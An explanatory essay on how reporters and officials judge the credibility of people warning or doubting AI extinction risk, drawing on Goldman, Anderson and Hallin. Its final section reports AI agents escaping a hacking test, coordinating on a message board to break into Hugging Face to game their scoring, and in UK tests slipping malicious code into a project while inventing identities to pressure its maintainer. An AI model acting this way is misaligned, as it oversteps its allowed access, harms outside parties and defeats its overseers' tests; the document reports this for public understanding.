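# How journalists and officials judge the credibility of AI risk sources

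## What makes a source credible to someone who cannot check its claims?

An AI risk source is a person or organisation that reporters or officials consult or quote on severe harm from artificial intelligence, whether the source warns of the danger or doubts it. The gravest disputed claim is that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans, known as extinction risk. Few reporters, legislators or civil servants can examine the technical case for or against that claim, so they mostly judge the people who make it. Philosophers disagree about how well anyone can do that.

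### The claims and the people who make them

The argument for extinction risk is usually that people could lose control of an AI system, meaning they could no longer correct it or switch it off. Companies build systems that outdo people at more and more tasks. Their training methods do not reliably produce the goals they wanted, and a capable system with the wrong goals may resist correction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told the BBC on 10 September 2026 that such systems could launch devastating cyberattacks or design dangerous viruses. According to Dong's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, a Chinese news report on that month's warnings, the BBC asked Hinton whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%. He replied that 10% was not unreasonable, and added that the risk is very hard to estimate because people have never made anything that might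 be cleverer than they are.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the same methods, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction. He argued that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that progress comes gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean).

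The people and bodies who speak on this question fall into several kinds:

- Lab chiefs run the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Dario Amodei heads one of them, Anthropic.
- Current and former lab staff know the work from inside. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade.
- University scientists include Yoshua Bengio, a professor of computer science in Montreal.
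- Advocacy groups campaign on the issue, and some also do research. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, does both.
- Outside evaluators, such as METR, test models that other organisations have developed.
- Government bodies include the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests models.
- Writers argue the case to the public. Eliezer Yudkowsky is co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
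- Sceptics, such as LeCun, doubt the danger and may belong to any of the other groups.

Many sources fit more than one description. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs, so a reporter could fairly introduce him as a scientist, a businessman or a sceptic.

### The one-sentence statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by a long list of people, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named the heads of three frontier labs among the signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, also signed (Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman), as did Stuart Russell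 and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Leaders from Meta, where LeCun then worked, had not signed.

The list on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page includes people from well outside computer science, such as Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, and Bill McKibben, who writes about climate change. It has two groups, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Amodei and Hassabis are in the first group although they run companies, and Altman is in the second with Bill Gates.

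According to its preamble, the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. It gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could sign it as readily as someone who expects extinction. A reader therefore learns who is worried and how eminent they are, but not why. For readers who could not have followed the reasons anyway, the signatories' names serve as the evidence.

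### Competence and honesty

Credibility is how far a listener judges a source to be both competent (likely to know) and honest (likely to say what it believes). A source can have one quality without the other. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (2025), the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time borrows the philosopher Christoph Jäger's distinction between a quack, who sincerely but wrongly thinks himself competent, and a charlatan, who poses as an expert knowing that he is not one.

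Attacks on AI risk sources likewise target either competence or honesty. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded". This questions Amodei's competence, since a deluded man believes what he says. Someone who suspects Amodei of exaggerating the danger to win favourable rules is questioning his honesty, and needs different evidence. A long list of scientific papers does not prove that a source is sincere, and someone who resigns out of sincere concern may still be unable to forecast anything.

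Coxon's case shows how easily knowledge of what insiders believe is confused with expertise. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote about Coxon the day after his warning drew wide attention. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended him against people spreading falsehoods about his career. Marcus thought Coxon's roughly three years at OpenAI and Anthropic put him in a position to report what people there believe. But he rejected the idea that the human species might be gone in five years, and considered some of what Coxon said outside his expertise. He complained that the media seldom distinguish between reporting what insiders believe and having the expertise to judge it.

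### Goldman's novice and two experts

Plato has Socrates ask, in the *Charmides*, whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only claims to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its modern form. In the situation that Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes, a novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinion of his own in their field that he trusts enough to decide between them. Goldman defines an expert by truth: someone with a substantial stock of true beliefs in a field, far more than most people hold, and the skill to answer new questions with them. A reputation for expertise is a separate thing, and a novice meets the reputation first. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might take the novice further:

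1. the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. the agreement of other experts with one side;
3. appraisals of the two by people who can judge them, including formal credentials;
4. the interests and biases of each expert;
5. their track records.

Bengio and LeCun are a fair test of the list because Bengio warns about AI risk, LeCun doubts it, and both made their names in the same branch of computer science.

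Their arguments do address the same points. According to Dong, Bengio wrote on 11 September 2026 that the labs' efforts to correct their models' goals may only hide the problem, because training can reward systems that cheat without getting caught. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models, or train them further, to not give dangerous answers. The two men also interpret the same events differently. Bengio took recent incidents as evidence that AI systems can already plan over days or weeks. LeCun blamed the rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run software they do not trust. A novice can confirm that an incident took place, but what it shows about the models is what Goldman calls an esoteric matter, which only specialists can assess.

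Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from the form of a debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Here both men have answers. Goldman also concedes that quick, polished answers are weak evidence, because skilled debaters have them too. Time cites a sharper objection from the philosopher K. R. Harris, who points out that flat-earthers are often very good at refuting arguments.

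Credentials do not separate Bengio and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton. Journalism's informal hierarchy of credibility includes ranking university researchers above company people, so a reporter who follows it might lean towards Bengio, but that is a preference between employers. In *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, Bennett (2022) accepts the political theorist Melissa Lane's point that credentials help when a qualified scientist faces a crackpot, and help much less when equally eminent scientists disagree. Moreover, the Turing Award jury honoured work on neural networks, and skill in building such systems may or may not carry over to predicting what far more capable ones would do.

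A source's interests look more promising, because a novice can often find out about them. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. LeCun has a plain commercial interest, since he argues that AI needs an entirely new kind of system that understands the physical world and chairs a company with its own ambitions in AI. Bengio's interest is less obvious. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence for governments, and much of his public standing now rests on AI danger. Goldman also warns that whole research communities may overstate their findings to attract funds. An interest does not make a person wrong, however, and as Time notes, the expert with nothing at stake may also know the least.

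Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Most people today cannot work out whether an eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such predictions right has demonstrated knowledge to people who lack it. Bengio and LeCun have both had a similar success, since anyone can see that the neural networks they helped develop work. But they largely share that success, and it concerns building AI, while they disagree about its dangers.

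Extinction forecasts are almost impossible to score. Hinton's 10% implied a 90% chance that humanity would still be here in ten years, and LeCun's lack of concern implies nearly 100%, so survival would favour LeCun by only about ten to nine. If humanity died out, nobody could score the forecasts. Nearer-term predictions are easier to score, but a listener would need some reason to think that a source who gets them right is also more likely to be right about extinction.

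### When more experts add nothing

That leaves the agreement of other experts, which is the evidence that the 2023 statement offers in bulk. Goldman's treatment of it is the most exact part of his paper. Take a claim H and an expert X who believes it. How far X's belief should move a listener depends on a ratio: the probability that X would believe H if H were true, divided by the probability that X would believe H if H were false. A second expert, Y, who also believes H should move the listener further only if

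P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

In a hypothetical example, a listener starts by giving H a 10% chance of being true. X would believe H 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. That is a ratio of four, so hearing X should raise the listener's estimate to about 31%. If Y is equally reliable and judges independently, hearing Y as well should raise it to 64%. If Y believes whatever X believes, Y will agree with X whether or not H is true, so the estimate should stay at 31%, even with a thousand such followers. Goldman's example is a guru with devoted disciples. A less devoted follower who agrees with X only 40% of the time also adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right.

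Experts can talk to each other and still judge independently. A second expert may rely on separate experiments, or may study the first expert's reasons, look for faults the first missed, and agree only when the faults turn out not to matter. The signatories of the 2023 statement probably differ in how independently they reached their views. Some had worked on the most advanced models. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, had taken his doctorate under Hinton, which makes their agreement slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers. But this does not mean Sutskever simply adopted Hinton's view, since LeCun also worked under Hinton as a young researcher and came to the opposite conclusion. The climate scientists and philosophers who signed broaden the list, but many of them presumably relied on what AI scientists had told them, and to that extent they should add little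 to a listener's confidence. People who doubt the danger because LeCun does should likewise add little to confidence in his view.

Counting names is a poor method for either side, because the smaller group can deserve more weight if its members are more reliable or think more independently. Surveys of AI researchers give a broader count than a list of volunteers, but they do not by themselves show how each respondent formed an opinion.

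### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more hopeful than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web can judge scientific testimony well enough for democratic purposes, and she tried out her method on global warming. As Bennett explains it, the method has four parts. The first is expertise, where the citizen ranks active researchers and leaders in the field above outsiders. The second is honesty, and conflicts of interest or a habit of misrepresenting opponents count against a scientist. The third is epistemic responsibility, which means being accountable to other researchers. A scientist who repeats a claim as if nobody had objected to it fails this test. The fourth is consensus among the experts who pass the first three.

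Bengio and LeCun both rank at the top for expertise. On responsibility, each has given reasons that at least have the form of an answer to the other side, although LeCun's remark about Amodei is not an argument. Anderson also distrusts researchers who take their ideas to the press before their peers, and both men now argue much of their case in blog posts, interviews and public talks. Another of her warning signs is associating with crackpots, but that test is hard to use here. Many sceptics would call the people who predict extinction crackpots, so a novice would have to settle the dispute before applying the test.

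Climate change suited Anderson's method because a strong consensus existed and a citizen could look it up. Where there is no consensus, she advises lay people to suspend judgement. Her method probably leads to the same advice on extinction risk, because winners of the same prize are on opposite sides.

### What a reporter can leave open and an official cannot

A reporter can publish a claim without judging whether it is true. Time draws on the media scholar Matt Carlson, who argues that journalists use quotations as a form of evidence and leave the burden of proof to the source. "Bengio warned" and "LeCun replied" are both accurate whichever man is right. In CBS News' September 2026 report *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, AI experts discussed whether to take the recent warnings seriously. The reporter still chooses the experts, their order and the words that introduce them.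 The political philosopher Alfred Moore told Time that journalists cannot be neutral in those choices: "You will be acting as a meta expert, no matter what you do."

Officials must decide how to respond to a claim even when they cannot check it. In September 2026, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Elon Musk called for slower AI development, members of both parties in Congress promoted bills to restrain it, and President Trump strongly opposed the growing calls for regulation. A legislator who finds Bengio and LeCun equally credible must still support such a bill, oppose it or take no action. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* describes the choice between acting before the evidence is complete and waiting for evidence that often comes late.

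Acting on advice also takes a kind of trust that belief does not. In Bennett's example, a woman with breast cancer accepts her doctor's account of the tumour and the possible treatments. She may still have good reason to refuse the recommended treatment if she thinks the doctor has misjudged what matters most to her. Similarly, an official could believe everything Bengio says about current models and still vote against a slowdown, out of concern that it would hold back medicine or help China get ahead. Another could think LeCun more likely to be right but vote for precautions anyway, because the mistake would be permanent if he were wrong.

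The *International AI Safety Report* does not require that second kind of trust. Its expert panel has members nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is about as close as the field comes to the official consensus reports that Anderson wanted citizens to consult, though its chair is one of the two scientists in the trial above. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026), points out that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so an official who trusts all of it still has to decide what to do.

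## Why were people who warned of AI catastrophe long treated as fringe?

For about twenty years, reporters and officials treated most people who warned that AI might kill everyone as fringe, meaning outside the range of people whose views deserve a serious reply. The claim sounded like the plot of a film, and the people who made it lacked most of the usual marks of expertise. By 2026, an official might disbelieve Bengio or LeCun but would probably not refuse to hear either of them.

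### Yudkowsky, his institute and the rationalists

The idea that machines could escape human control began with respected scientists. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, Turing's colleague in wartime codebreaking, wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He said it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it odd that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point.

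Eliezer Yudkowsky, unlike either man, built a career on the danger. He left school after eighth grade and taught himself. In 2000 he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, according to Asher (2023). In 2009 he started LessWrong, a web forum where the rationalists gathered. Borella (2025), writing on a patent-law blog, describes them as a loosely affiliated community interested in human reasoning, cognitive biases and the long-term risks of technologies such as AI. Yudkowsky's best-known works are a long series of essays on clear thinking and a Harry Potter fan-fiction novel of more than 600,000 words.

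Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues published most of their arguments on an online forum and on blogs, so no journal had refereed them. Readers argued in the comments, but many shared the writers' assumptions. Even Kaj Sotala, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, found in a review with Roman Yampolskiy that blogs, books and commentaries dominated the early literature.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite that finding in their own review of work on AI and existential risk, a term that covers extinction and comparably permanent disasters. They left out the blogs and searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024, narrowing 233 entries to 81 peer-reviewed papers, because they hypothesized that such journals hold arguments to rigorous standards. They still found bold claims with little support. One paper predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its "own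 mortality". If Bareis and colleagues read these papers fairly, reporters who ignored the forum writers for lacking peer review were relying on a poor guide to quality in this field. The review doesn't show how good the forum arguments were, since it excluded them.

Yudkowsky's lack of degrees made him easy to criticize. In *apologies if this is inappropriate here but I wrote an article showing*, a post on SneerClub, a forum for mocking rationalists, Macdonald compared him with ten other people who had written about AI. Macdonald used the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Yudkowsky scored 13 and ranked eighth of the eleven by citations, about the level of a mid-tier professor. Because none of the others held views as extreme as his, Macdonald concluded that people should treat those views as fringe. Macdonald also suspected that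 exposure on Twitter and podcasts determined who got a hearing, since the top four researchers on the list hardly appeared on podcasts.

Other users pointed out that the scale for professors came from medicine. One reported an h-index of 8 on one search engine and 20 on another. More seriously, the list omitted Hinton and Bengio, who have far more citations than anyone on it and both came to share the concern. Another commenter was angry that a writer at The Atlantic had called Yudkowsky an "AI expert". That label is hard to give or deny fairly, because no university had a department for the subject he wrote about.

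The rationalists' vocabulary was another barrier. For example, they use the term p(doom) for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Most people associate probabilities with a record of similar cases. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can show that it rained on about 30% of such days. Rationalists also use probability for a degree of belief, which a person can hold about something that has never happened. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, an exchange that involved a New York Times reporter, one participant suggests that this difference could explain a "disconnect" between them. The rationalist usage is respectable in statistics, but it gives a reporter a number that nobody can compare with past results.

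Warnings of AI catastrophe also resembled religious prophecy, in which a small group claims to know that the end is near and says that something close to paradise may follow if people heed the warning, in this case by building AI correctly. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) emphasizes this likeness with chapter titles such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". Every earlier prophecy of the end of the world has failed. Those failures can't show that such predictions are always false, because nobody would have been left to record a success, but they do show how readily people make them without good evidence. In Goldman's terms, someone would probably be predicting doom whether or not it was coming, so a listener should give little weight to the prediction itself and look to the reasons behind it.

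### Bostrom's book and the famous names of 2014 and 2015

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had the credentials that Yudkowsky lacked. Oxford University Press published his *Superintelligence* in 2014, and it became a bestseller. Bostrom argued that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable AI could have almost any goal. Staying switched on and gathering resources would help it achieve most goals, which gives it a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it. It might also behave well while it is weak and change its behaviour once people can no longer correct it.

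Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the planet and everyone on it into paperclips. The example illustrates how an AI could be dangerous without malice. It is also easy to laugh at, and many people who heard of *Superintelligence* probably learned little else about the book.

Famous people took up the warning the same year. Stephen Hawking issued one in an article with the physicist Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and others, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Prompted by a new Johnny Depp film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, they asked readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to summoning a demon.

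In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, published an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. Hawking and Musk signed it, and so did Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. The letter did not mention extinction, so LeCun could support it without accepting Bostrom's conclusion. Many news outlets still illustrated stories about AI risk with pictures of the Terminator. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he worried about evil killer robots no more than he worried about overpopulation on Mars.

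Hawking and Musk could easily get newspapers to cover warnings of AI catastrophe, but Hawking was a physicist and Musk a businessman, so an AI researcher like Ng could fairly treat both as outsiders. Russell, himself an AI researcher, was harder to dismiss but less famous. Bareis and colleagues think that eminent scientists gave the idea considerable legitimacy, but that figures like Musk brought sensational claims into the scientific debate and made a sober assessment harder.

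### The collapse of FTX

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. By 2022 it was a large funder of work on AI risk. Many of its members were also longtermists, who give great moral weight to people who may live centuries or millennia from now and therefore care strongly about preventing human extinction. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, helped found the movement and gave longtermism its name.

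MacAskill had also encouraged the young Sam Bankman-Fried to earn a fortune and give it away. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became a major figure in effective altruism and one of the Democratic Party's most visible donors, according to The Point's *Homo Algorithmicus*. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 with billions of dollars in customers' money missing. Two months later, Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s.

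Neither scandal had any bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but FTX raised a fair question about honesty. People who believe that humanity's future is at stake might think it right to exaggerate a danger, just as Bankman-Fried's critics suspected him of thinking that good causes excused bad conduct. MacAskill and other leaders of the movement condemned what Bankman-Fried had done, but listeners could not be sure what those leaders privately believed, so they had a new reason for caution.

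It is hard to tell how much FTX's collapse lowered the standing of AI risk sources in particular. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and public interest in AI soared. The people who had thought longest about AI risk were now in demand as commentators, but a reporter looking into their backgrounds would quickly find links to Bankman-Fried.

### Hallin's three spheres

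In *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of American reporting on Vietnam, the media scholar Daniel Hallin divided the subjects of news into three spheres. Journalists behave differently in each:

- In the sphere of consensus, they assume that everyone agrees. They see no need to quote an opposing view and may openly celebrate the shared value.
- In the sphere of legitimate controversy, where elections and debates in Congress belong, they try to be neutral and give each side its say.
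- In the sphere of deviance, they place people and views that they and the political mainstream consider unworthy of a hearing. They leave these out, expose them or make fun of them.

The boundaries are unwritten, and reporters may not notice when they apply them. Hallin used the Vietnam War to explain how a view can cross them. Early in the war, opposition to it was mostly in the sphere of deviance. Coverage became more critical as officials and members of Congress began to disagree, because reporters could then present the war as an ordinary dispute between respectable people. On this account, journalists tend to follow divisions among the powerful, and protesters alone rarely move a view into legitimate controversy.

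Before 2023, some dangers of AI, including biased algorithms and facial recognition, were already matters of legitimate controversy, but extinction was not. Reporters tended to ignore the people who warned of it or write about them as colourful characters, and seldom condemned them.

Hallin's theory needs some adjustment here because the mainstream that mattered included scientists as well as politicians. A politician who took up extinction risk in 2015 would have had to contradict prominent AI researchers such as Ng. Division among AI scientists could therefore help persuade journalists to treat dissenting views as legitimate, as division in Washington did during the Vietnam War.

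### The White House briefing of 30 March 2023

At the end of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, in which it asked AI labs to pause training their largest systems for six months and questioned whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In a TIME article soon afterwards, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

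Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both warnings with the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, on 30 March. According to the White House transcript, he asked about the letter first by saying that "one thousand of the world's smartest people" wanted the government to regulate AI, and then asking whether it would. Jean-Pierre gave a straight answer, saying that an existing document, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, directly addressed a number of the challenges in the letter. That was true of safety and civil rights, which were already respectable concerns, but the Blueprint has nothing on losing control of civilisation, and her answer did not address that part of the letter.

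Doocy then cited "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", without naming Yudkowsky or TIME, as saying that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause. He asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that this did not sound good. The transcript records laughter from her and others in the room, and she remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She said again that the government had a comprehensive process, and later that it was taking the matter very seriously. When Doocy repeated the line about everyone on Earth, people in the room laughed again.

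Hallin's boundary may explain why the same reporter got two different reactions within a couple of minutes, but the warnings also differed in other ways. The first had a thousand names behind it, while the second had a single anonymous expert and Doocy delivered it as a joke. Jean-Pierre may have been laughing mainly at him, and her policy answer was nearly the same both times. Still, the laughter suggests that officials and reporters felt no risk in treating the claim as funny. They would hardly have laughed at a warning of a terrorist attack. Five days later, when a reporter asked President Biden whether AI was dangerous, he said that it could be, but that this remained to be seen.

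Yudkowsky's claim also lost its qualifications as it was repeated. He had written that extinction was the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI in anything like current circumstances. Doocy turned this into a flat prediction about AI development in general. In his report on the briefing, Asher put Doocy's condition about a pause in quotation marks, as if Yudkowsky had said it. Asher also named Yudkowsky's institute and immediately afterward wrote that the White House had seen "the letter from the institute", though that institute had not written the letter. Readers would have had little chance of learning what Yudkowsky had argued.

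### Marshall and the RAND footnotes

Open ridicule became less common after 2023, but distrust of the people behind the warnings remained. After Coxon's resignation, Josh Marshall, the founder and editor-in-chief of the political news site Talking Points Memo, wrote about them in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* (17 September 2026). He admitted that he was not qualified to judge the dangers of AI himself. He normally tries to point readers to people who know the subject and argue in good faith. But he had learned that Coxon spent his formative years among London rationalists, and he considered the popular versions of their ideas absurd. It gave him pause that so many people who predict doom came from that world, though he added that the absurdity of those ideas did not mean AI was fine.

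In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published by Talking Points Memo on 6 October, Marshall called rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists the "REL nexus". He noted that they were everywhere, both among the people who build AI and among those who warn about it. A friend wrote to him that the risks could be real even though these people were strange, and sent him a report by RAND, a think tank that has long had close ties to the US government and military.

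Marshall responded two days later in Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*. He liked the report's recommendations, which he summed up as making sure new systems are safe before anyone builds or releases them, and giving public institutions a say. He noted that governments already control munitions and some kinds of cryptography this way. Then he looked at the footnotes, which by his account led overwhelmingly to Bostrom, MacAskill, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, and to the institutes around them. He called this a "garbage-in, garbage-out problem". He would not take these people's word for anything, but he could not say who the reliable narrators were.

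Marshall had a reason for treating the two halves of the report differently. He could judge the recommendations himself by comparing them with rules he already understood, but he had to rely on someone's word for the size of the danger, so the reputation of the people cited in the footnotes mattered.

One reason to discount such a report is that it may rest on few independent sources. Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord all worked at Oxford, and Yudkowsky wrote a paper with Bostrom. If RAND's analysts simply adopted a claim from this circle, their agreement adds no evidence for it, however respected RAND may be. If they checked the claim, their agreement adds some evidence. In the earlier example of Goldman's ratio, one expert's word raised a listener's estimate from 10% to about 31%. If the analysts would endorse that expert's claim 90% of the time when it is true and 60% when it is false, their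 endorsement raises the estimate to 40%. A second, fully independent expert as reliable as the first would have raised it to 64%.

Shared assumptions are a related problem. Bareis and colleagues object when writers begin with "if AI became able to do this" and soon treat that ability as a given. When everyone in a small field makes the same unexamined assumption, comparing authors will not reveal it.

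Footnotes can also mislead a sceptical reader. An analyst may cite Bostrom to define existential risk or to disagree with him, and neither use makes the report depend on his judgement. For years hardly anyone else wrote about the subject at length, so any careful report would have had to cite these authors, whether they were right or wrong. The pattern Marshall noticed is therefore weak evidence against the risk, but it is a good reason not to count RAND as a second, independent source, which is close to Marshall's own conclusion.

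The people in the footnotes also disagree with one another. In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten, while Yudkowsky considers doom nearly certain. The rationalist who discussed probability with the New York Times reporter said that many in the community were critical of scenarios in which catastrophe comes within a few years. Some people probably worry about AI because they spent years among rationalists. Others were already worried and joined the rationalists because they had found nobody else to talk to, so membership does not explain their belief.

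Duncan accuses the rationalist community of having fostered abusive experiments and race science, as well as odd ideas, and argues that this history matters now that former members are asking for the public's trust. It matters most when they ask to be believed because of their character or judgement, and much less when they publish experiments that others can repeat.

A person's association with a group is weaker evidence of their views when the group is larger. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the AI industry, coined the label TESCREAL for seven movements. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* goes through them, from transhumanism, which seeks to enhance human beings, to effective altruism. Bareis and colleagues draw on Gebru and Torres, and trace both the philosopher Toby Ord and the investor Marc Andreessen to longtermism. Yet in 2023 Andreessen listed existential risk among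 the ideas he regards as enemies. A reporter therefore can't tell from the category what either man thinks about the danger.

Sceptics also cite one another, so the same caution applies to them. Readers who would discount RAND's report because it cites Bostrom should also treat Bareis and colleagues as not fully independent of Gebru and Torres.

RAND's researchers do not all share one view either. In May 2025, one of them, Vermeer, argued in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would not be easy for AI to cause human extinction. He had co-written a separate RAND report on the question. Marshall could compare the footnotes of the two reports. If both cite Bostrom and Ord, an analyst can cite them without accepting their conclusions.

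## Can reporters and officials check technical claims, and who can check for them?

Reporters and officials can check much of a technical claim without understanding the technology. They can find out who did the work, who paid for it, when and under what instructions it was done, and whether the published evidence contains the number in the headline. Marshall could do all of that without trusting anyone in RAND's footnotes. He could not easily tell whether a test was well designed or whether its result would hold under other conditions. For that he would need specialists, and many of those with the closest access to the newest AI models work for the companies that build them.

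### Checking a report that AI models broke out of a test

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A careful reader would first note that OpenAI ran the test on its own models and wrote the first account of what happened. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off powerful products. But Hugging Face had announced an intrusion five days earlier, on 16 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had its own logs and little to gain from inventing a break-in, so it is a good source on what happened on its servers, though it could not see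 what went on inside OpenAI.

It also matters what OpenAI told the models. A model that breaks into a company has shown skill, and if it did so against its instructions, it is also hard to control. The test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks for AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag.

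The fullest outside account of the instructions is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit, investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it did anything else. Nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests, to measure the most they could do. The agents also sent one another requests on a message board they had improvised, and may have taken these for instructions.

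The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. A reporter could correctly write that a few per cent of all the agents took part or that 58% of those on the board did. The first figure is how often an agent with such a task ended up attacking a stranger's servers, and the second is how often agents did so after finding others that were already cheating. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

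Impossible tasks also raised the numbers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI did not publish the full transcripts of what each agent wrote and did, but it gave about 1,300 of them to METR and Redwood. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version and could remove anything else that was not already public. METR stated that the public version notes any removal important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, though METR is better placed to know than they are.

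The transcripts changed the explanation of why OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On the first day, OpenAI wrote that the models had done it to obtain the test's solutions, and Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported that they did it to cheat. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the models had already worked out how to produce the flags but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. This was still cheating, but a reporter who explained the motive in July would have got it wrong.

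OpenAI had also written in July that its security team discovered the activity internally. In August it disclosed that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. Axios reported this under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining records, but did not reproduce the incident. They could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also had far too much to read, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR warned that these copies made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they had lied.

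A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to a repetition. The institute gave agents a fictional hacking challenge 122 times. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) describes agents that tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

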